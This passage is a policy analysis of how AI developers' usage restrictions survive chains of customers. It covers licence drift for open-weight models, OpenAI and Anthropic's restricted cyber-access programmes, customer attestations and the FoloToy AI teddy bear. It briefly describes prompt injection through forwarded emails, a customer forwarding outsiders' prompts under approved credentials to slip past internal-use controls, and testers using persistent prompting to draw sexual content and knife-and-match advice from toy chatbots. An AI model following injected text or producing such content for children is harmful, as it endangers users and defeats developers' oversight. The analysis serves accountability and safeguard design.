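No study appears to have measured how often customers who build on hosted models pass restrictions on to their own users, because most contracts between them are private. The evidence is better for open-weight models, because their developers publish the licences, and many of the people who build software on the models publish theirs too.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of AI models with the licences of the software projects that used them. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for files of Python code that named them. They then checked that the code ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models, and they compared the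 two licences for each pairing of a model and a project.

Of the 362,424 classifiable links between models and the projects using them, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In about 85% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one. Machine-learning licences often forbid harmful uses and require others to keep the restrictions, while permissive licences restrict very little. Only 0.4% of the projects using models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that type. The overall conflict rate is much lower than this suggests because many of the models had few restrictions to pass on.

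These results depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate at the same stage fell to 1.1% when Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from an earlier study, and was 3.2% with the European Commission's table. They explain that traditional tables do not account for the special terms of machine-learning licences. Their own table includes the rule that a project must carry the model's original terms, even if its code has a different licence.

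That rule may catch many harmless cases. A project often contains only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The project's licence then covers the code, and the model's Hugging Face page still shows the original restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge they are not offering a definitive legal interpretation. Their study is good evidence that programmers seldom repeat a model's restrictions in their own licences, but weaker evidence that a third of them broke the law.

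*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, also found this tendency one step earlier, when people adapt one model to make another. Licences tend to drift from commercial and restrictive types towards permissive ones, even where the original terms contain an explicit flow-down clause. For example, the licence for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, requires anyone who passes on the model or a version of it to include a copy of the agreement, but some people who adapted Gemma models put looser licences on their versions.

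Carelessness probably explains much of this. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects would disappear if the programmer chose a different licence. In those cases the programmer could have passed the restrictions on, but may not have known about them or may have picked a familiar licence out of habit.

These habits may well carry over to hosted models, at least at the far end of a chain of customers. A tutor who sets up a chatbot in an afternoon is no more likely than a hobby programmer to study a developer's policy. Large enterprise customers, however, have lawyers, pay for access and can lose it, so they probably preserve restrictions far more often than people who download a model for free.

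The consequences of losing a restriction also differ for a hosted model. The developer keeps some control over the model, so a missing clause removes only one of several safeguards. Claude will refuse the same requests whether or not the student ever saw Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic can still suspend the builder.

In a first look at hosted models, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects using proprietary API services also had permissive licences, but they left the interpretation to future work. The figure probably doesn't show that restrictions were dropped, because anyone who copies such code also needs an API key, and they must accept the developer's terms to get their own. The greater concern is an app that the public can use through its owner's key, and the licence on the app's code doesn't show what the owner tells those users.

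### Three handovers

Long chains are a problem even if most companies do their job. Suppose that each handover preserves a restriction 90% of the time, and that a failure at one handover doesn't affect the chance of a failure at the next. The restriction would then survive two handovers 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The tutor's chain has three handovers, from Anthropic to the builder, from the builder to the tutor, and from the tutor to the student. In roughly a quarter of such chains, the student would never receive the restriction.

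The 90% figure is illustrative, not measured. If each handover preserved the restriction 99% of the time, it would remain in place after all three handovers in 97% of chains. If each preserved it only 50% of the time, it would remain in 12.5% of chains. To keep the restriction in 90% of chains, each handover would have to preserve it about 96.5% of the time.

Real handovers are unlikely to be independent. A builder that writes careful terms probably also makes its tutors write them, so failures would cluster in badly run chains. The share of chains that keep the restriction would be 90% if failures clustered completely and 70% if no chain failed more than once. The assumption of independence therefore matters less than the rate at each step.

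Which companies fail to pass on the restriction matters more than how many do. A builder generally uses one standard contract for all its customers, so if that contract omits the restriction, it reaches none of the tutors on the platform. If nine builders out of ten pass the restriction on, but the tenth has half of all the end users, the success rate is 90% by number of builders and at most 50% by number of end users. A developer that wants to check whether the restriction is being passed on should therefore start by reading the standard terms of its largest platforms.

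It can also shorten the chain. Customers who bought Claude through Vertex AI under the 2024 terms had an agreement directly with Anthropic, so the restrictions did not have to pass through Google's contract first. xAI can limit handovers further down the chain, because it requires an order form to permit further building and can therefore decide case by case whether to allow another one. In the tutor's chain, a builder that served students directly would cut the handovers from three to two. If each handover keeps the restriction 90% of the time, the share of chains that keep it would rise from 73% to 81%.

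## Can a developer forbid redeployment altogether?

A developer can go further and let its direct customers use the model only internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do with their least restricted cybersecurity models. The chatbot builder could then use the model to look for flaws in its own software, but not to power the tutor's chatbot.

These models can do far more damage than ordinary ones. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes an OpenAI test on complex hacking requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is offered only to approved organisations, completed 95%. Some of that gap is probably due to the Cyber model refusing less often rather than being more skilled.

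OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products. In late November, OpenAI's terms prohibited resale, proxying (forwarding other people's requests to the model), embedding (building the model into a product) and any other "downstream access" for customers or outsiders. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is open to individuals as well as organisations and covers work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

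### Keeping customer traffic out

The travel company might want Daybreak for its security team while its booking assistant keeps serving travellers. In June 2026, OpenAI would have required it to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. By November, OpenAI allowed both activities under one account, as long as the company turned Daybreak on only for internal projects and approved staff. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for a particular project or group. The booking assistant uses a different project, so the usual safeguards still apply to travellers' questions. For GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model that needs its own approval, API requests must also come from approved internet addresses.

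Anthropic uses a similar method. According to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a special permission applies only to the workspaces an administrator assigns it to. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out the rules of Anthropic's main security programme as of early December, adds that the default workspace cannot be one of them. On Team plans, however, the permission covers every user, and the customer cannot limit it to some of them. A Team customer may not serve any outsiders from that account without separate approval.

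These controls should prevent most accidents, but they are less effective against a customer that breaks the rule on purpose. A company's server can forward a stranger's prompt with an approved project's key from an approved internet address, so the request would carry the same credentials as an employee's.

Anthropic also limits the number of users in some tiers of its programme. The three tiers are Defense Access for ordinary security teams, Red Team Access for penetration testers, and Specialized Access for those who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. An organisation can have up to 75 approved users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access, and if it exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose that access. If 1,000 organisations held Red Team Access, at most 75,000 people could have seats. The developer has no such ceiling with ordinary enterprise access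 or with Defense Access, which has no default limit on an organisation's users.

### Which of Anthropic's programmes publish a rule?

Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026 to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, and initially restricted what they could do with the model's findings. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Opens Mythos Vulnerability Data to Third Parties* describes the original condition as a blanket non-disclosure agreement. Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that on May 18 Anthropic began to let participants share information about threats with others who might have the same weaknesses. Anthropic does not appear to have published a rule on whether Glasswing members could build Mythos into their own products.

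Anthropic's published rule for the Cyber Verification Program allows only internal use by default. Participants need separate approval for each service or product they want to offer customers, and Anthropic can remove them for serving customers without explicit approval.

Anthropic appears to have published no rule on outside users for the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers access to Mythos's biology capabilities. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of new models, describes the programme's purpose as professional research and development. A laboratory that runs experiments for drug companies could not tell from this whether its clients' work would qualify.

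Anthropic's general contract does not settle the question either. The trusted access clause in its Service Specific Terms neither permits nor forbids redeployment. It reserves Anthropic's right to set extra terms for each programme, which participants must accept before they get access. Participants may have privately agreed to a strict rule on redeployment, but outsiders cannot assume this when judging how far the access restriction reaches.

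### Steering the model and receiving its output

An approved partner's customers can benefit from its work with a restricted model without prompting the model themselves. In its August 2026 announcement, reprinted in Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, OpenAI promised that "access to the underlying models remains with the approved partner".

This distinction matters because a person who can write prompts can choose the target, rephrase refused requests and keep trying until an attack works, while a person who receives a report gets only the results of a task that someone else ran. But a report that contains a working attack is dangerous in itself, so keeping outsiders away from the model does not make all its output safe to share.

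Anthropic bases its rules for outside customers on this distinction. In a managed service, the participant's staff use the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a tool that runs on the model, but they cannot give the model instructions or read what Anthropic calls the model's "raw output". Any other product is unconstrained, including one that lets customers write prompts. In early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for managed services and constrained products, but only for defensive ones whose data it could retain. Unconstrained products were not yet available.

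The table shows how these rules, and OpenAI's, apply to some harder cases. Where neither company addresses a case directly, the entry gives the most natural reading of their rules.

| Case | Can the outsider steer the model? | Does the outsider receive its output? | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm tests a client's systems | No, though the client sets the scope | Yes, after staff review | Needs approval as a managed service | Probably needs the partner programme |
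| A vendor's scanner shows clients selected findings | Only by choosing what to scan | Yes, but not the raw text | Needs approval as a constrained product | Needs the partner programme |
| An agent analyses a customer's email for staff | Possibly, through the text of the email | No | Probably allowed as internal use | Probably allowed as internal use |
| The same agent replies to the customer | Possibly, through the text of the email | Yes | Not available if the customer sees the model's own words | Forbidden under ordinary approval |
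| A contractor works in an approved team | Yes | Yes | Outside testing firms must apply themselves; unclear for individuals | Unclear |

Under Anthropic's rules, a small penetration testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a client reference or a statement of work, but once approved, it still needs a second approval to use the model for those clients. A researcher who looks for flaws in other companies' software to claim a reward counts as an internal user, as long as the researcher works independently. What counts as internal use therefore depends much more on whether the work is for a client than on whose system the model examines.

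OpenAI's rules are less clear. They let Daybreak users test systems that belong to others with explicit permission, which a client would normally give. But they forbid users to extend Daybreak to "customer-facing workflows", which may include tests for paying clients. Pipeline's text lists penetration testing among the services partners provide, so OpenAI probably expects firms to join the partner programme before they do this work.

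A scanner raises a different problem, because a client who cannot write prompts can still choose what it scans. A thief could submit stolen code and receive a list of its weaknesses. The vendor can prevent this only by checking that clients have the right to scan what they submit. The meaning of "raw" is also unclear, because neither company appears to have published how far a vendor must edit or summarise a finding before clients may see it. This matters because a detailed finding can help an attacker as much as a defender.

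An internal-use restriction can stop outsiders from receiving the model's answers, but it cannot guarantee that only employees influence what the model does. Suppose the travel company's security team uses an agent to examine suspicious emails that travellers forward. The text of each email enters the model's prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for such attacks, but even a robust model can fail. Banning outsiders' text would defeat the purpose of both programmes, since security teams need the model to read malware and other material that attackers wrote.

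Who counts as part of an organisation can also be unclear. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. A contractor who works inside the approved team might meet Anthropic's other requirements for the higher tiers, which include a company account, a company-controlled device and a background check. OpenAI refers to "approved internal users" but doesn't specify whether contractors count. Anthropic requires a separate application for each Claude account, so a subsidiary would have to apply if it has its own account, but apparently not if it shares its parent's.

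### What the restriction costs

A strict ban keeps the model from many of the people who need protection. A small hospital may have no security team to apply for access, or nobody with time to use the model if the hospital were approved. In the announcement that Pipeline reprinted, OpenAI acknowledged that "too many defenders still lack access". The ban is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's preference for applicants who could strengthen security for others, because the firms that protect the most organisations usually do so by selling them products and services.

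The restriction also favours established companies. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Glasswing started with 12 founding partners and about 40 other organisations. The founders included Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft, and the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. The last three are also in OpenAI's partner programme. A smaller competitor has to do without the model or spend time qualifying for it.

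Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to prove that they qualify, for example with a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of an international association of incident response teams. A small testing firm without such proof must be at least a year old, have at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide evidence of recent client work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand was slowing reviews in early December.

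Anthropic could also offer customers something that its programme did not yet let other vendors offer. Its product Claude Security scans customers' code and suggests patches, and according to Anthropic, it ran on Mythos 5.1 by September. In October, Anthropic was still not accepting applications from participants who wanted to sell scanners built on the programme's models. It may have had safety reasons for starting with a product it controlled.

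The developers accept these drawbacks because they may otherwise have to refuse everyone access to the riskiest capabilities. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards had created friction for well-intentioned security work, and that checking users would let it reduce that friction. It also expected other capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon. That expectation weakens the case for a permanent ban on sharing.

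By August, OpenAI was emphasising the benefits of wider access. According to CyberScoop, the company warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", then argued that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial". Anthropic said in October that it aims to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can".

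### How the bans loosened in 2026

OpenAI's programme grew in less than a year from a pilot for vetted users into a network of companies that sell products based on its restricted models. When the programme started in February, OpenAI offered even more capable or permissive models only by invitation. On April 30, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

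The first large exception came in June, when a new OpenAI partner programme let selected firms use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in the products and services they sold. OpenAI's ordinary terms still forbade embedding. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that direct access to the model stayed with those firms. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*, one of them, Check Point, planned to start with tightly controlled defensive uses and expand as it tested its protections against misuse.

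In August, OpenAI announced 16 partners, including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG, and gave them access to both Daybreak tiers. By December, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* described two forms of partnership. In managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model. In product integrations, customers receive "curated outputs" inside tools they already use. Elastic, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models in its security software to help sort alerts. Sophos uses them to check whether attackers could exploit a weakness, and analysts review the proposed fixes. OpenAI had in effect gone from banning embedding to banning it only without OpenAI's approval.

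Under OpenAI's November terms, more organisations could benefit from the programme, but the least restricted use of the newest models stayed with a smaller group. Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, while users of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed Daybreak Red for the same reduction.

Anthropic widened its programme more unevenly. In July, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, participants could not use their special access through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* recounts that when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, a few months after US export controls had interrupted global access to Fable 5, only a set of US organisations could use it at first. In October, Anthropic added the three tiers and opened applications for managed services, and by early December it had opened applications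 for constrained products.

Some vendors may have found the October rules stricter than the earlier arrangement. In August, the security company NopSec announced that its admission to the Cyber Verification Program would make its platform faster and more reliable for users, with fewer blocked requests. In October, Anthropic required separate approval for such products and was not yet accepting applications for them. Existing participants kept access to the models they already used under their old terms, so NopSec may not have had to change anything.

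Both companies relaxed their rules to let more outsiders receive results, but their published rules still did not provide for a product in which a participant's unvetted customers write the prompts. Approved staff can therefore serve many clients without increasing the number of people who can prompt the model. For example, a firm with 75 seats might produce reports for 500 clients with no more than 75 people writing prompts.

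### Vetting the end user in someone else's app

Anthropic also has an arrangement under which it allows redeployment but checks the end user. An organisation that uses Claude through another company's app can ask that company for an enrolment link, connect its account to Anthropic and apply directly to the Cyber Verification Program. If Anthropic approves it, the organisation can turn on Defense Access or Red Team Access inside the app. It cannot get Specialized Access this way.

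The app's maker decides whether to support this and for whom. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user asked how to enrol and learned that Cursor offered the option to enterprise teams but not to individual subscribers.

This arrangement gives the developer a direct relationship with an organisation it would otherwise deal with only through intermediaries. It suits professional security teams, which have a reason to apply and credentials to show, but would suit a mass-market product much less well. Few travellers, for example, would prove their identity to Anthropic before asking a booking assistant about a flight.

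## What do customers have to declare, and how reliable is it?

A developer that cannot inspect a customer's business often relies on attestations, which are formal statements by the customer about who it is, how it will use the model or who its users are. Customers make some of these statements on application forms and others by accepting a contract that contains them.

The amount of detail customers have to declare varies greatly. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a short form that most new customers complete to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock (AWS is Amazon's cloud division). Google Cloud requires customers to consent to its Advanced AI addendum before they can turn on Advanced AI models, a category that includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and several OpenAI models. OpenAI's application for Daybreak, its restricted security programme, is more demanding.

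| | AWS form for Claude | Google Cloud consent | OpenAI Daybreak application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer declares | Name, website, industry, intended users and intended use | That the person consenting can bind the organisation | Identity and professional use of the model |
| How often | Once per account or group of accounts | Once per project | On applying, with further questions possible later |
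| What happens before access | Software accepts the form and access starts immediately | Software checks the person's permissions | OpenAI reviews the application |
| If the product changes | AWS's instructions mention no new form | Only a new project needs new consent | The customer must answer any questions OpenAI asks |

### The declarations in order

Customers usually first declare that the person signing up can commit the organisation to a contract. Anthropic forbids anyone to accept its Commercial Terms for an organisation without the legal authority to bind it, and customers warrant in section L.1 that they are authorised to enter the agreement. Google Cloud makes the person acknowledge the same authority, but its software checks only for a permission that comes with the platform's administrator role. An engineer may have that role because they run the servers, even if they have no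 right to sign contracts. On Bedrock, customers accept an outside developer's licence just by using that developer's model for the first time. AWS advises organisations that want to read the licence first to block the model until they have done so.

If the engineer had no authority, the company might later argue that it never agreed to the terms. That argument would be weak if the company had let the engineer appear authorised, or had used and paid for the service for months. A false statement about authority therefore creates a legal risk for the developer, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will misuse the model.

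Next, the customer identifies itself. AWS asks for a company name and website, though individual developers and students can give a personal portfolio or GitHub profile instead. The form has no field for the company's owners, so someone Anthropic had banned could set up a new company and fill in every field truthfully. AWS also requires a valid payment method, which at least links the account to a bank or card issuer that has probably checked the holder's identity. OpenAI asks Daybreak applicants whether they are a government entity or are applying in direct support of government work.

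Customers then describe what they will use the model for. The AWS form allows about 8,000 characters, but apparently nobody reads the description before access starts. *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*, AWS's reference page for programmers who submit the form by software, lists four specific errors: missing permissions, a server fault, too many requests and input in the wrong format. A nonsensical description in the right format would therefore presumably pass.

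AWS does stop some customers. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a user reported that AWS had rejected their form and asked them to explain the intended use in a support case. The error message was about the account's authorisation, so it is unclear whether any answer on the form caused the rejection. According to the instructions for GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for US government work, customers' answers determine whether they get access. But customers can avoid the form by sending their requests for Claude to a different AWS address, called bedrock-mantle.

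OpenAI requires Daybreak applicants to complete the whole application accurately, and warns that wrong or missing information may delay or prevent their admission. Anthropic's Commercial Terms contain no equivalent requirement. Under those terms, customers warrant their authority and their rights to the text they submit, but not the accuracy of how they describe their business.

The AWS form for Claude includes a question about whether the users will be internal, external or both, which is the question that bears most directly on redeployment. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, ticked the box for internal employees but not the one for external users. If every customer answered accurately and kept the answer current, Anthropic could use the forms to estimate how many of its Bedrock customers serve the public.

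The answers are probably not that accurate. Suppose the travel company uses Claude to summarise staff reports and declares that its users are internal, then later launches its booking assistant from the same account. AWS's instructions describe the form as a one-time requirement, so the company could leave "internal" on record while thousands of travellers use the model. This would not necessarily break any rule, since Anthropic's ordinary terms allow redeployment. A form submitted from an organisation's main account also covers its other accounts, so a subsidiary's chatbot could operate under an answer that the parent company gave about its own staff.

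Customers can also declare external users by mistake. AWS publishes sample code for submitting the form that leaves the company's name and industry blank but fills in the field for intended users with "1", the code for external users. A programmer who filled in only the blanks would declare external users even for an internal tool.

Some customers must also promise safeguards for children or for high-risk uses. Anthropic requires products that serve minors to meet additional guidelines. Under its Usage Policy, a company that lets Claude steer a robot near people must have someone who can stop the robot at any time, and must enforce limits such as maximum speed without relying on the model. Customers accept these duties as part of the policy, which does not require them to send Anthropic any proof.

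OpenAI also leaves much of this work to its customers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells app developers that they are responsible for making sure their users comply with child protection laws. It suggests that they consider possible misuse from the earliest stage, since safeguards are harder to add later.

The last stage would be a renewal or an audit. Section D.2 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the services. It sets no schedule and does not mention inspections. A customer could respond with another written statement, which would leave Anthropic with two attestations and no independent evidence. Anthropic would learn more by asking for a test account on the customer's product. OpenAI also requires Daybreak members to answer questions after they have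 access, but the reliability of their answers depends on the evidence OpenAI asks for.

A customer's duties can change without any action on its part, while the answers it gave at the start stay the same. Anthropic can update its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* lists clarified protections for children and teenagers and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, all effective November 20, 2026.

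### The AI teddy bear

The best public evidence on how developers vet customers comes from children's toys with AI chatbots. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several such toys. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. FoloToy was a business customer of OpenAI, and Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default.

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that PIRG testers, using simple but persistent prompting, got detailed explanations of sexual fetishes from the bear, Kumma. In one conversation, Kumma then asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore. When the testers switched Kumma to a model from Mistral, another AI developer, the bear told them where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches.

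OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG published these results. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that FoloToy had violated its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and that its rules "apply to every developer using our API". Those rules already applied to FoloToy before the tests. OpenAI said it monitors compliance, but in this case the evidence it acted on appears to have come from a consumer group's tests of a $99 toy.

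FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys, and its chief executive, Larry Wang, promised an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). Later that month, FoloToy put the toys back on sale after what it called a full week of rigorous review. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards.

It is still unclear which model the bear used next. When sales resumed, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had restored access. Neither company responded to a request for confirmation. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, which cited FoloToy's website, Kumma instead now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

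For a report published in March 2026, PIRG then tested how easily a new toymaker could get access by going through the developer sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as a card number and an email address. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the five platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

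According to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." If so, the developers did not need to detect a lie, because the applicant's purpose was clear from its name.

PIRG tested ordinary sign-up, which involves no salesperson, so its results reveal little about how the same companies vet large enterprises or applicants to restricted programmes. It also built simulations rather than selling a toy, so it could not show whether a developer would have caught a real product later. The test does show that someone can start building a children's product on several major models without being asked whether it is for children. Anthropic did ask, but the answer would protect children only if Anthropic acted on it.

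OpenAI replied to PIRG that all developers must follow its strict policies on minors, that it acts against those who break them, and that it uses classifiers, programs that automatically label harmful content. It had previously said that keeping minors safe was the toymakers' responsibility. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, objected that companies without a child-safe version of their own chatbots were letting "anyone with a credit card" build a chatbot for children. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic's minimum age is 18.

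FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when PIRG did this work, although OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored FoloToy's access. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have lied about the model, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also have bought access through an intermediary, in which case OpenAI might not have recognised it as the customer. A parent who bought the bear could not tell which explanation was correct.

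Google has a stricter rule that forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini. Some of those claims may have been false, but Google could have found the same listings and asked the sellers about them.

PIRG repeated its toy tests in 2026, after FoloToy and Alilo had both promised to improve. FoloToy's Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", and FoloToy had described its own review in almost the same words, so a developer could not have told from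 the statements which toy would be safer. PIRG had to hold long conversations with the toys to find out, because the filters on the bunny and another toy became less reliable as conversations went on.

A few days after PIRG's 2026 report, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18, and had stayed up despite the contradiction. On December 4, LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amazon had removed most of the toys. Buyers had never dealt with the models' developers, so the retailer could do more to keep the toys from children than a developer's sign-up form could.

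### Written assurances in other industries

Facebook accepted a similar assurance in the Cambridge Analytica affair. A researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, and passed some of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the affair had affected up to 87 million people. When it learned of the transfer in 2015, it removed the quiz and demanded that everyone who had received the data certify that they had destroyed it. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both certified this. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. Cambridge Analytica denied this.

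Facebook sent auditors to the consultancy's offices only after those reports, more than two years after learning of the problem. Britain's data protection regulator asked them to leave so that they would not interfere with its investigation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened.

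Like Facebook, an AI developer gives outside companies access through an API and may not see what they do afterwards. FoloToy's safety audit resembles the deletion certificates because both came from a company that had already been accused of breaking the rules and had an obvious reason to offer reassurance. Facebook could not take back data that others had copied, but an AI developer controls its hosted model and can stop further use if it discovers a false statement. It still cannot recall answers that people have already received, such as a working cyberattack.

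The US Department of Defense has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to score their own computer security against 110 requirements. They lose one to five points for each requirement they don't meet, so scores can range from 110 down to −203. According to the US Department of Justice, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142.

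MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows that a very inaccurate score can stay on a government record for more than two years, including almost a year after the company has learned the truth. But it is only one case, and it came to light because the score was so wrong, so we cannot tell from it how accurate contractors' scores usually are. The Department of Defense has since begun to phase in a programme that requires outside assessments for some contracts.

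Like defence contractors seeking contracts, AI customers seeking access have an incentive to describe their safeguards favourably. They can also be honestly mistaken, for example if a small company believes that its filter works when it doesn't. But AI developers are in a worse position than the government. Defence contractors assess themselves against a fixed list, whereas an AI customer can describe its intended use so vaguely that the description is almost impossible to prove false. Also, under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses from those who defraud it, and whistleblowers can receive part of the money, while a developer would normally have to rely on its contract. The risk of losing an API account may not be enough to make customers fill in forms accurately, since even the threat of triple damages did not produce an accurate score in defence contracting.

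### What a signed statement is worth

Attestations still have uses. They give the customer notice of the rules, so a toymaker that has confirmed its product is for adults cannot plausibly say that it never thought about children. They can support a claim for damages if the developer relied on a false statement and suffered a loss as a result. They can also make it easier to end the relationship, because a developer that finds the toy on a shelf marked "ages 3 and up" can point to the false answer without having to show that the toy harmed a child.

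An attestation does not prove that a customer is telling the truth, and people who intend to misuse a model have the strongest reason to lie. Suppose that 10,000 organisations apply for access and 100 of them intend misuse. When the developer asks about their plans, 99% of the honest applicants and 95 of the 100 dishonest ones give an acceptable answer. If the developer rejects the rest, it turns away 99 honest applicants and five dishonest ones. Of the 9,896 organisations it admits, 95 (0.96%) intend misuse, compared with 1% of all applicants. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar whenever dishonest applicants can easily guess the right answer.

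The same form works much better for finding customers who have nothing to hide. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applicants plan to make products for children, and 90% of them say so. The developer then has a list of 180 companies whose products it can test, instead of having to search all 10,000. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should want at least a list like this. Most toymakers would probably answer honestly, since they advertise to parents and may not realise that a model needs extra safeguards for children.

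The developer can also ask for facts it can check. It can't verify a statement like "We take child safety seriously", but it can compare a product's declared name, web address and intended age group with what the public sees. If the product is on general sale, the developer can do this without the customer's help. A claim that only employees use the model is harder to check from outside, because the public may not see a tool whether it is truly internal or shared privately with a few outsiders.

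## What can the developer see of users it has no dealings with?

If a customer falsely claims that only its employees use the model, its requests may show otherwise. For example, the developer has reason to doubt the claim if a supposedly internal tool sends homework questions from thousands of different people. But the developer can notice this only if it can tell those people apart and examine what they asked.

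Suppose the student in the tutor's chain asks the chatbot for help with a scam email. The request must carry the chatbot builder's account key, which is the same for everyone who uses the builder's bots. The builder may also add an end-user identifier, a code that separates this student from its other users. Safety classifiers then check the text and can stop the request. The developer or the cloud host may log the prompt and the answer so that software or staff can later examine them alongside other requests.

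### How one user becomes many, or many become one

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers send a code called a safety identifier with every request if individual users interact with the model. The customer creates the code for each user, for example by hashing the user's email address. Hashing turns the address into a string of characters that is always the same for that address but does not directly show it. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same person without learning the person's name.

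Anthropic has a similar optional field. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Metadata*, a reference page for programmers who use Anthropic's software kit, describes it as an external identifier that Anthropic "may use" to help detect abuse. Anthropic tells customers in *API Safeguards Tools* that passing on these identifiers is "up to you", but that it can pinpoint violations more precisely if they do.

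Neither company's code reveals a user's age, location or nationality. That missing information mattered when US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 in June 2026. The codes only help tell users apart, and whether they do so depends on how the customer assigns them.

Suppose three students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, use the tutor's bot. Each logs in five times in a week and sends two prompts each time, for 30 prompts in all. Ana and Chloe ask about their essays. Each of Ben's ten prompts looks harmless, but together they build a scam. The developer's software would recognise the scam once it had linked five of his prompts.

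| Code the builder sends | What the developer sees | Would it recognise the scam? | Whom would a block cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
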